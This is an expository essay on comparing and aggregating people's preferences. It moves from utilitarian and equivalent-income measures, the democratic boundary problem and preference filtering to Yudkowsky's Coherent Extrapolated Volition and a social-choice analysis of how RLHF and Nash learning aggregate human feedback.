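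Ng accepts surprising consequences of his view. He recommends research on stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, which he says would produce intense pleasure that doesn't fade as one gets more of it. Many people would refuse to spend their lives that way even if they expected to enjoy it. Ng calls a preference irrational if it lowers a person's own happiness and does not come from ignorance or concern for others. By this definition, someone who chose a less happy life because she valued knowledge for its own sake would be irrational. That is a controversial claim about what makes a life go well, and better ways of measuring happiness could not settle it.

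He also grants that measuring happiness is far harder in practice than finding out how people rank options, so for most policy decisions he would add up unweighted dollars.

### Income in a reference situation

Marc Fleurbaey has developed a measure based on people's preferences instead of their feelings. We choose reference conditions, such as good health, for every part of life except income. A person's equivalent income is the income at which she would consider life under those conditions exactly as good as her actual life.

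If Sen's disabled man has an income of 50 and would give up 20 of it to be free of his disability, his equivalent income is 30. A healthy neighbour with the same income has an equivalent income of 50, so the disabled man counts as worse off, even if he is cheerful.

The difficulty is choosing the reference situation. Suppose Ida and Jon each have an income of 50 and moderate asthma, but Ida cares more about her health.

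| | Ida | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 50 | 50 |
| Equivalent income if the reference is good health | 30 | **45** |
| Equivalent income if the reference is severe asthma | **80** | 55 |

Ida would give up 20 to be healthy and would need 30 more to put up with severe asthma. For Jon, both amounts are only 5. Ida counts as worse off if the reference is good health, but Jon does if it is severe asthma, even though nothing about their lives or preferences has changed. Good health seems the more natural reference, because two healthy people with the same income then count as equally well off, whatever their tastes. This reason appeals to fairness rather than to any fact about Ida and Jon.

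Equivalent income lets us compare people's levels of well-being, so it suits maximin and leximin. Adding up equivalent incomes would require assuming that a dollar of equivalent income matters equally to everyone, which is as doubtful as it is for ordinary dollars. A related problem arises with a measure that uses reference prices instead of reference health. Paul Samuelson called adding up such figures a "perversion". Caradonna and Raines find that even if everyone's figures use the same prices, people's utilities may not share a common unit, and adding up the figures can reverse the ranking of two tax reforms that raise the same revenue.

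### Comparisons as ethical choices

Every standard so far has required a decision that measurement can't settle, such as which options are possible or which state of health to use as the reference. Peter Hammond goes further and treats comparisons between people as expressions of ethical choices. On this view, saying that a dollar matters ten times as much to Ben as to Ana means that it would be right to take up to ten dollars from Ana to give Ben one. Hammond derives difference comparisons from trade-offs like this, and level comparisons from judgements about which of two people's situations it would be better for someone to be in.

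This explains where the planner gets the weights in Harsanyi's theorem, which the premises don't fix. It also gives us a reply to the man in Robbins's example. If his claim about his caste expresses a view about whose interests matter, we can reject it on moral grounds without measuring anybody's satisfaction.

But a planner who accepts Hammond's view loses a common way of justifying her choices. She might want to give Cal the money because he needs it more. If "he needs it more" only expresses her willingness to give it to him, it can't also be her reason. People also compare how well off others are when they have no choice to make. A nurse who must treat patients in order of arrival can still wonder which of two is in more pain, and her answer may be wrong.

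On a more moderate view, choosing a standard is partly an ethical matter, while applying it is mostly a factual one. Once we have chosen good health as the reference, we can find out that Ida's equivalent income is 30 by asking her or watching what she chooses, as Robbins recommended for preferences. But d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that thoroughly rational observers may disagree completely about how quickly extra income loses its value, and that social choice theory can hardly resolve the conflict.

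But the choice of standard is limited. Caradonna and Raines show that, if people's preferences among gambles are varied enough, only three rules and simple combinations of them add up utilities that share a unit under the paper's definition. One rule adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, another scales them from 0 to 1 before adding them, and the third multiplies them, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. The rules differ only in which common unit they use.

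### Working with a range of exchange rates

A planner who can't defend one exact scale may still be able to rule out many scales. Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We can answer no without knowing exactly how Nero's utility compares with theirs, because his gain would outweigh their losses only if we gave his utility an absurdly high weight.

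Under what Sen called partial comparability, the planner considers every set of exchange rates between people's utilities that she finds defensible, and ranks one option above another if its total is higher under all of them. If she allows any positive rates, this settles little more than the Pareto principle does, but if she allows only one set, she gets a complete ranking.

For Ana, Ben and Cal, let one unit of Ben's utility count as 1, one of Ana's as a and one of Cal's as c. The totals are

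P: 9a + 9 + c

Q: 6a + 5 + 4c

R: 10a + 2 + 2c.

Suppose a and c could each be anywhere between 1/2 and 2. P always beats R, because its total is higher by 7 − a − c, which is at least 3. But Q beats P by 16 to 15.5 if a is 1/2 and c is 2. If the planner can narrow both ranges to between 2/3 and 3/2, P beats Q as well, by at least 1.5. She still can't rank Q against R, but she doesn't need to, because P is better than both.

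The hard part is deciding which exchange rates are defensible. The planner could take them from several standards, such as survey answers and equivalent incomes with different reference situations, and rely only on rankings that all of them support. But if she has to include every view, she will be left with almost no rankings, as Greaves and Lederman found when they considered requiring unanimity about lives. One such view might be that of a man who thinks his caste feels ten times as much as another. She needs a reason to exclude it, which might be that nothing about human bodies or behaviour supports his claim, or that it is wrong to count people that way.

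Agreeing on a range of exchange rates does not settle which rule to use. Suppose everyone accepts rates between 2/3 and 3/2 and agrees where each person's zero is. The lowest utility is then at least 2.67 under Q, at most 2 under R and at most 1.5 under P. Maximin therefore picks Q and the sum picks P at every rate in the range, so measuring the rates more precisely would not change either choice.

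## Whose preferences count, and which of them

A planner who has decided how to weigh people's utilities against each other still has to decide whose utilities to include. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem, and they have mostly discussed it as a question about voting.

In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius gives the example of the 1998 peace agreement for Northern Ireland. People in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland voted on it in referendums, while the British government acted for people in Great Britain. A unionist might have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called both electorates gerrymandered. Even if both were committed democrats, they could not settle their dispute by voting, because they would first have to agree on who could vote.

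Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, calls this the problem of constituting the demos, the group entitled to decide. We can't vote on who belongs to the group until we know who may vote, and deciding that democratically would require an earlier vote, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about the group's boundaries.

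Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that this regress arises only if a democratic decision needs democratically chosen rules. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, guarantees everyone a fair say. The people then debate an issue and vote unanimously. Their decision seems democratic even though a monarch made the rules. This is convincing, but it shows only that somebody can draw a boundary without a vote. Where to draw it depends on why we want people to decide together.

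### Citizens, subjects and everyone affected

Most countries count the preferences of their citizens, mainly those who live there. According to *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), this once made sense because people who lived near each other dealt with each other most often, on the widest range of matters and with the greatest effect. Now that trade, pollution and war reach across borders, living nearby is a poor guide to how much people deal with and affect each other. Arrhenius mentions the Barsebäck nuclear plant in Sweden, whose location the Swedish parliament controlled. The Danes had hardly any say, although all of Copenhagen lies within 40 kilometres of the site.

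The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who has to obey the decision. This group can be much larger than the citizenry, because states also claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism abroad. Arrhenius argues that it could be larger still. A Swede could be prosecuted if she went to South Africa and broke the law there, so in one natural sense South African law already binds her, even if she never goes.

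The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests are at stake. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces it at least to Roman private law, which held that "what touches all must be approved by all". The principle explains why Danes should have had some influence over Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant near Copenhagen, and why Icelanders should have none over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas.

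Nozick objected to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have some influence over it. In his example, a woman receives four proposals of marriage. Her choice greatly affects all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Arrhenius answers that influence comes in different kinds, so the woman can have a veto while the men may only plead their case. This saves the principle, but her right to choose her own husband now mostly determines which kind of influence each person gets.

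*Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that the effect of a decision on people usually matters more to how it should be made than to who should make it. A woman turning down several men should be sensitive to their feelings, but they should not get a vote. In some cases, the effect on people should not guide the decision either. Candidates for a university post have the most at stake in the appointment, but the committee should choose the best candidate, not the one who needs the job most.

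A planner can count someone's utility without giving them a vote, so Nozick's objection doesn't affect her much. The all-affected principle is a doubtful way to allocate votes, but it is a good starting point for deciding whose utility to count. If an accident at Barsebäck would harm a Dane as much as a Swede, the Swedish planner needs a reason to leave the Dane out. If she thinks she owes more to her fellow citizens, that is a reason to give his utility less weight, not to ignore it.

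Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests. If we measure interests by utility on a common scale, a weighted vote between two options gives the same result as the utilitarian sum. If P is better than Q by 3 units for Ana and 4 for Ben, but worse by 3 for Cal, P wins by 7 votes to 3 and its total utility is 4 units higher. So anyone who weights votes this way needs the same comparisons of utility differences between people as a utilitarian.

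### What a newcomer changes

The aggregation rule determines how much it matters if someone is wrongly included or left out. Suppose Dee from the earlier example, or someone new, joins Ana, Ben and Cal.

| Newcomer | Utility under P, Q, R | Sum picks | Maximin picks | Compensation test picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | P | Q | R |
| Dee, if a unit is worth 10 dollars to her | 0, 5, 4 | Q | Q | R |
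| Dee, if a unit is worth 400 dollars to her | 0, 5, 4 | Q | Q | Q |
| Eli, if a unit is worth 10 dollars to him | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | P | R | R |
| Gus | 0, 0, 0 | P | All tie | R |

When utilities are summed, adding a person can change the choice between two options only if that person's utilities for them differ by more than the totals do. P's total is 4 units higher than Q's, so adding Dee, whose utilities for P and Q differ by 5, can reverse the order, but adding Eli, whose utilities differ by at most 0.2, can't.

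Under maximin, Eli's preferences alone determine the choice, because he is the worst-off person in all three plans. The choice moves from Q to R, so Eli gains 0.2 units, Ben loses 3 and Cal loses 2.

The compensation test weights Dee's utilities by what she can pay. If a unit of utility is worth 10 dollars to her, R's advantage over Q falls from 350 dollars to 340 and R still wins. If her utilities are the same but a unit is worth 400 dollars to her, R comes out 50 dollars behind Q, and P comes out 1,690 dollars behind Q.

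Gus has nothing at stake, so he makes no difference to the sum or the compensation test. A planner who uses either can include the whole world, since people with no stake won't affect her choice. She can't do this with maximin, because Gus has the lowest utility under every plan and all three plans tie. Including him doesn't affect leximin, which picks Q again.

### Those who cannot state a preference

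Policies also affect young children, animals and people not yet born. These groups can't take part in a decision, but Arrhenius notes that others could represent them.

*Defining the demos* objects to basing membership in the electorate on interests. It argues that democracy is about people acting together, so only agents can have a vote, and not everything with interests is an agent. The paper proposes instead to limit what voters may do to outsiders. For example, a town could run its own affairs as it liked but could not dump its sewage in the river. This works when voters can avoid doing harm. It doesn't help much with energy policy, where almost every option does some harm to people born in the next century, and someone still has to judge which harms are acceptable.

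Animals at least make choices. Researchers can measure how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest, and compare that with how hard she will push for food. This shows how the hen ranks nests and food, but not how her gain from a nest compares with the extra cost of eggs to a shopper. Robbins's doubt about comparing two people therefore applies even more strongly to comparing a person and a hen.

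How much animals count also depends on the rule. Under the utilitarian sum, if each of 1,000 hens gains 0.01 units from a larger cage, their total gain is 10 units, enough to outweigh a large loss to any one of Ana, Ben or Cal. If a hen's life counts as worse than any human life, maximin gives her the same power as Eli. Because she has no money, the compensation test counts her welfare only to the extent that people are willing to pay for it.

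Future people can't show their preferences, even through their behavior, so whoever speaks for them has to guess what they will want. Rawls's primary goods are easier to use here than utilities based on preferences, because it is safer to guess that people will want freedom and income than to guess their tastes.

Some choices also determine who will exist. Suppose the planner can add Gil, who would have a utility of 3, to plan Q without affecting anyone else. The total rises from 15 to 18, but the average falls from 5 to 4.5 and the lowest utility falls from 4 to 3. Creating Gil is therefore better by the sum but worse by average utility and maximin.

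For a fixed group of people, the choice of zero doesn't affect how the sum ranks the options, but it can when the options differ in who exists. If we subtract 4 from everyone's utility, Gil has −1, and adding him lowers the total. So the planner must decide which lives are worth living before she can use the sum. The compensation test can't settle whether to add Gil, because he has no earlier position against which to compare his welfare.

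### Spite and envy

We can't say who has a stake in a decision without saying which preferences count. Arrhenius considers a man whose disgust at a neighbour's reading or sex life seriously damages his well-being, but doesn't think the man should have any power over what the neighbour does. The planner can reach that answer only by leaving out the man's disgust or by giving the neighbour a right that outweighs it.

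Harsanyi wanted to respect people's own preferences, but he excluded any that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. If such preferences counted, and 1,000 people each gained 0.01 units from watching a woman's humiliation while she lost 5, humiliating her would raise the total by 5 units. Leaving out spite would also change the original table. If 3 of Ana's 10 units under R are pleasure at Ben's bad luck, removing them cuts R's advantage over Q to 50 dollars, and the compensation test selects P instead.

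Harsanyi argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others. In his view, someone who wants to hurt people still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it, so his hostile preferences shouldn't count.

Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences doesn't fit easily with the rest of his theory. When his impartial observer imagines being someone, she takes on that person's tastes, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find plausible as a way of respecting each individual's perspective. So when she imagines being a sadist, she must take on his sadism too. Excluding it therefore requires a further moral principle, and people dispute that principle in some of the cases where it matters. For example, a man may see his wish for his brother's murderer to suffer as a wish for justice, but Harsanyi's planner may consider it resentment and exclude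 it.

### Preferences about what others get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He thought a utilitarian should count people's personal preferences, which are about what they get for themselves, but not their external preferences, which are about what other people get.

Dworkin gave the example of a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. If everyone counts, the pool wins by 55 to 45. Dworkin objected that this counts the swimmers twice, once for their own wish to swim and again through the admirers' wish for them to have a pool. If we ignore the admirers, the theatre wins by 45 to 40.

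The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied, correctly, that nobody is counted twice. Each of the 100 people has one preference, and Dworkin refuses to count 15 of them. Both men appealed to equality, so equality alone can't tell us whether to use the filter. Dworkin's filter is more persuasive when the external preference is that some people should get less because of their race or religion, but then the preference is objectionable because of its contempt, not because it is about others.

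A filter on all external preferences also removes kind ones, such as a father's wish for his daughter to get a good education. A planner who uses it can't count people's concern for hens, so the hens need their own rows in her table.

The filter can also conflict with the Pareto principle. In an example Sen published in 1970, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would rather the prude had to read it. Both therefore prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. If we count only each man's preferences about his own reading, the lewd man gets the book. A supporter of the filter has to say that a unanimous preference carries no weight when it depends on preferences the filter excludes.

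### Laundering preferences

In his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*, Goodin looked for reasons to filter out some preferences that come from the idea of respecting preferences itself. One is that people have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes. If she wants us to ignore her craving, we respect her by ignoring it. Another is that people who have to defend their choices in public tend to drop preferences they are ashamed of. He also argued that if we satisfy people's preferences because we respect people, we have a reason not to satisfy preferences that degrade someone.

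The case for excluding the smoker's preference is the strongest, because the standard is her own. But this filter misses a bigot who has no wish to lose his prejudice. Public debate might shame him into silence in a tolerant town, but in a hostile town it would silence a gay couple. The appeal to respect excludes the bigot's preference everywhere, but it relies on a value he rejects.

### What people would want if they knew more

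Other filters correct preferences instead of removing them. In Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If we want to help Fred, it seems wrong just to hand him box A.

Harsanyi made a similar distinction between the preferences people show and their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This filter is less controversial than one that excludes spite, because its standard is mostly factual. In Fred's case there is little to argue about, since he would agree as soon as he looked in the boxes.

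Deciding which of a person's preferences to count becomes harder when more information changes what she cares about. A patient who watches a film of her operation may refuse to have it, even though she learns nothing new about the risks. She knows more than before, but her earlier decision may have been better. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how vividly to present them.

A better-informed version of a person may also want things that are no use to the actual person. If Cal knew everything about wine, he might choose a vintage that the real Cal can't tell from table wine. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking what the informed Cal would want for the uninformed Cal. This solves the problem with the wine, but the informed Cal must then judge what is good for someone with different tastes, which is the same kind of judgement the planner found difficult.

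### Preferences shaped by hardship

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to ask why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if their lack of options has shaped those wants. He didn't object to people deliberately training themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended. He was concerned about changes that people neither notice nor choose. His standard is autonomy, which is difficult to apply because the fox and the Stoic may report the same preferences.

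Sen applied the point to poverty. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows. He thought the widows had learned not to complain about, or even notice, conditions that were often worse than the men's. If a planner filled in her table with these answers, maximin would direct help to the widowers.

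The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a more definite standard. She listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, education and control over one's surroundings, and held that a society should bring everyone above a threshold in each. A woman without access to clean water falls below a threshold even if she doesn't mind the lack.

Nussbaum presents her list as a view about what a good life requires, so people can dispute what is on it. A deaf person may not regard hearing as something he lacks. A nun has given up property without being deprived. Nussbaum could answer that the list is about opportunities, and that the nun had the opportunity to own property and chose not to use it. This is a good answer for the nun, but a weaker one for someone who has never had the opportunity and says she doesn't want it.

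The planner can doubt some of what people say without overruling them. She can treat the widows' health as poor when she decides where to build a clinic, and still let each widow decide whether to visit it.

### Expensive tastes

In a 1981 article, Dworkin imagined a man named Louis who deliberately acquires a taste for plovers' eggs and fine old claret. Louis now needs more money than other people to be as satisfied as they are. A society that aims at equal satisfaction has to give him that extra money.

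Louis could have the same utilities as the disabled man in Sen's example, and each rule would then give the two men the same income. Most people would want to treat them differently, but a table of utilities doesn't record why someone needs more money.

Rawls held that people are responsible for their own aims. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe this as a division of labour in which society provides a fair share of resources and opportunities, and individuals are responsible for how they use them. Responsibility is therefore the standard for deciding which preferences count.

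The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that many people never chose their expensive tastes. Suppose one child grows up loving photography and another loves fishing, which is much cheaper. Cohen thought that if it is unfair for someone to be worse off because of a disability he didn't choose, it could also be unfair for the photographer to be worse off because of a hobby he can't help loving. Dworkin replied that the photographer identifies with his taste and wouldn't want to be rid of it, whereas most disabled people would like to be rid of their disability. This distinction fits a drug craving, which an addict may want to be rid of, better than it fits deafness, since some deaf people don't want to hear. Whether choice or identification makes people responsible for their tastes is as contested as the questions the planner was trying to settle.

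### Idealising everyone before combining them

All these filters require somebody to choose a standard. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, wanted to avoid having programmers choose one for everyone else. In an essay on what goal to give an AI far more capable than humans, he proposed that the AI work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were and had grown up further together.

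The proposal applies several filters. More knowledge would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes, and his wish to be a better person would filter out some of his spite. Fred might want to kill a man called Steve but also believe hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he might be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. In that case, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants. The standard comes from Fred himself, just as it comes from the smoker in Goodin's example.

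The AI would then look for wishes that many of these idealised people share. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. If preferences were simply added up, each person in the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much, so the AI would need to compare how strongly different people care. It would also need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules while writing the essay, and suggested that they might belong in a later system that humanity chose for itself.

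*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, argues that the AI should put everyone's utility on some common scale and add it up. The post assumes a fixed population, because otherwise people would have a reason to create others who share their preferences or to get rid of those who don't. In the comments, one reader suggested that the AI should leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it. Another replied that this would protect a kidnapper who gets much of his satisfaction from keeping a slave.

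Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide later whether to include chimpanzees. Infants are a problem because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only her own wishes might turn her into something other than an adult human. He would rather let everyone's combined wishes decide what should happen to her.

He also accepted that the majority could abuse this power. If 80% of idealised people turned out to be selfish, they might exclude the other 20%. They might also let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the victims would have no say and only the kinder minority would object. He refused to write in a list of rights to prevent this, because he thought he would get some of them wrong and would be imposing his own values. At most, he would let someone look at the result beforehand and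 stop the AI, though that person would also be applying her own standard.

The proposal depends on idealised people agreeing about enough, and Yudkowsky gave some reasons to hope they would. Many disagreements come from factual mistakes, which more knowledge would remove. Hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up.

But people can disagree without being mistaken. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a simulated world. Teaching the hunter-gatherer computer science might give him the scientist's interests, but it would do so by turning him into a different sort of person. The academic and the financial adviser in Broome's example could likewise go on disagreeing however much they learned about each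 other's careers.

Yudkowsky granted that different reasonable starting definitions of what people would want might lead to different results, each best by its own criteria. Someone has to choose a definition before the AI can work out which one people's idealised selves would choose, much as someone has to choose the first voters before a group can vote on its own membership.

If the idealised wishes didn't agree, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to conclude that humanity has no common wish, and to shut down or ask its programmers. That is a sensible precaution for a machine with so much power, but a planner who has to pick P, Q or R by Friday needs a rule for choosing when people still disagree.

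## What AI training on pooled judgements maximises

AI developers also have to choose for people who disagree. One person may want a blunt chatbot and another a tactful one, but both use the same model. Developers often decide how the model should behave by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns many people's judgements into one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard version.

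1. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and then to imitate a smaller set of good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same question. Labellers, who are often paid contractors, pick the better answer from each pair.
3. Developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score, so that the scores predict the labellers' choices.
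4. They adjust the language model to write answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting far from where it started, because the scores become unreliable for unfamiliar kinds of answers.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If answers y and z have scores r(y) and r(z), it predicts that a labeller picks y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

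The formula ignores who the labeller is. If two labellers disagree about a pair of answers, it treats their disagreement as noise around a shared opinion. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when people really want different things, fitting one set of scores is both estimation and a decision about how to trade one person's preferences off against another's. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

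### The Borda count again

Halpern and colleagues show that if developers have unlimited comparisons for one question and can give each answer any score, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn rival.

The proof is short. Raising an answer's score raises the share of comparisons that the model predicts it will win. If the prediction is below the answer's actual share, a higher score improves the fit, and if it is above, a lower score does. At the best fit the two are equal for every answer, so

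Borda(y) = the average over rivals z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929 while working out how to rank the players in a tournament.

An option's Borda count depends on which other options are on the list, and so does its score. The preferences of Ana, Ben and Cal among P, Q and R form a cycle, so each option wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same score. Suppose these options are a chatbot's answers, and we add a paraphrase of R that everyone finds exactly as good as the original. Each version of R loses to Q and beats P two times out of three, so adding the paraphrase raises Q's share of wins to 56%, lowers P's to 44%, and puts Q first.

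This is a practical problem because language models often write the same answer in several slightly different ways. One fix is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but somebody has to decide which answers count as similar.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before they fit the scores. This leads to a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote.

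Suppose 60% of people rank a blunt answer first, a tactful one second and a vague one last. The other 40% rank the tactful answer first, the vague one second and the blunt one last.

| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against tactful | Wins against vague | Average | Majority votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | | 60% | 60% | 60% | **2** |
| Tactful | 40% | | 100% | **70%** | 1 |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

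The Borda count puts the tactful answer first because nobody ranks it last, while Copeland's rule puts the blunt answer first, although 40% of people like it least. Halpern and colleagues mention a standard criticism that the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Whether that is a fault depends on how much each group cares, which neither rule measures. Yet a developer can switch from one rule to the other through what looks like a routine data-cleaning step.

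### Ranking against a unanimous preference

A real reward model can't score each answer independently. It has to score answers that no labeller has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text, and changing one answer's score changes the scores of others.

Suppose a very simple reward model scores answers only by their length, which it can either reward or penalise. Everyone prefers a 110-word answer to a 100-word one, and prefers both to a 500-word one. Penalising length fits these preferences best, because it gets two of the three comparisons right, and those two have the largest differences in length. The model then scores the 100-word answer above the 110-word one, even though everyone prefers the 110-word answer.

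Real reward models use far more features, but Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that covers any number of them. If a model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, then for a broad class of fitting methods, including the standard one, there are some answers and some group of people for which the model reverses a unanimous preference. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and labellers are rarely unanimous anyway. But it means a developer can't assume a reward model satisfies even the Pareto principle, which the Borda count does satisfy.

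### Why the data don't contain the sum

The scores might still approximate the utilitarian sum, since they come from how often people choose each answer and not just from rankings. Suppose 60% of people prefer a new answer to the old one by 2 units of utility, and 40% prefer the old one by 6. The new answer lowers average utility by 1.2 units, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2.

If each person chooses as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, with their own utilities as the scores, the first group picks the new answer 88% of the time and the second picks it 0.25% of the time. The new answer wins about 53% of all comparisons (0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 0.25%), so RLHF gives it the higher score.

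Suppose instead that everybody prefers the new answer by 0.12 units. It again wins about 53% of comparisons, but average utility rises. If each labeller compares the two answers only once, the two groups produce the same data, so no analysis can distinguish them, however many labellers there are.

This happens because the choice formula flattens out as preferences get stronger. Somebody who prefers an answer by 2 units already picks it 88% of the time, so caring three times as much can raise that by at most 12 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises for any formula in which the chance of choosing an answer isn't proportional to the difference in utility.

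Asking people more than once would help. If everyone answered the same question again without remembering their first choice, 87% of the divided group would repeat it, compared with 50% of the group with mild preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per labeller can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under some assumptions about its structure. How long people take to decide may also show how much they care.

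But even these methods assume a common scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, preferring an answer by 2 units means picking it 88% of the time, so the unit of utility measures how consistently a person chooses. If Ana labels carefully and Cal is tired and often clicks the wrong button, Ana's preferences count as stronger. Ng's proposal to count noticeable differences in happiness had a similar weakness.

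### How much utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far the result can fall short of the best average utility. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))),

where β is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At β = 5, someone with a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y picks x 99.3% of the time.

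The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

best achievable average utility ÷ average utility the method achieves.

A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each labeller makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 when β is large. The loss can be greater when people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks her favourite reveals nothing about how much she prefers it.

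The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5% of people have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special answer and 0.01 for each of the others. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so every answer wins half of its comparisons against every other. No method can find the special answer except by luck, even though its average utility is about 0.025, compared with about 0.01 for each of the others.

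RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The exponential loss comes from the penalty in step 4. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers, a, b and c. One person in 2,500 has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a and c. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. The original language model almost never writes c, and the penalty stops it from learning to, so training can only move it between a and b. The average utility of a is 0.1 and that of b is 0.0004.

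If nearly all the comparisons involve c, however, b scores higher than a. It beats c about 4 times in 10,000, because a few people strongly prefer it, while a beats c about 3 times in 10,000. RLHF then moves the model to b, and average utility is 250 times lower than it could have been.

That example requires labellers to spend nearly all their time on an answer the model hardly ever writes. In the standard method, the model writes the answers that labellers compare, so the mismatch should be smaller. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can still be at least about β without any mismatch, but leave open how much larger it can get. The exponential result is therefore a good reason to be careful when reusing old comparisons, but it doesn't reliably indicate the loss in a typical training run.

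### What Nash learning improves

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two versions of the language model, rather than giving answers scores. Each version writes an answer, and people pick the one they prefer. The aim is to find a version that no permitted rival beats more than half the time.

The permitted rivals include the version with the highest average utility. Nash learning's version wins at least half of its comparisons against that version too, and Gölz and colleagues show that its average utility is therefore lower by at most the unavoidable factor of about β/2. This guarantee holds whichever pairs the labellers compare and however tightly the penalty limits drift.

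If P, Q and R are the only answers and drift is unlimited, Nash learning gives each of them a third of the time, which reflects the cycle in people's preferences. If an exact copy of R is added, the two copies share R's third, and P and Q keep theirs. Near copies can still affect the result.

Nash learning still can't recover information that the comparisons don't contain. It picks the new answer that wins 53% of comparisons, even if 40% of people lose 6 units each. It also always gives the blunt answer in the earlier example, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF, but it doesn't maximise the sum, and it may do worse than the Borda count for a particular population.

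### The labelling pool sets the weights

These results assume that the labellers are a fair sample of the people the model serves. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when some people supply more labels than others. Its two main assumptions are that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, and that questions come in the same proportions in training as in use.

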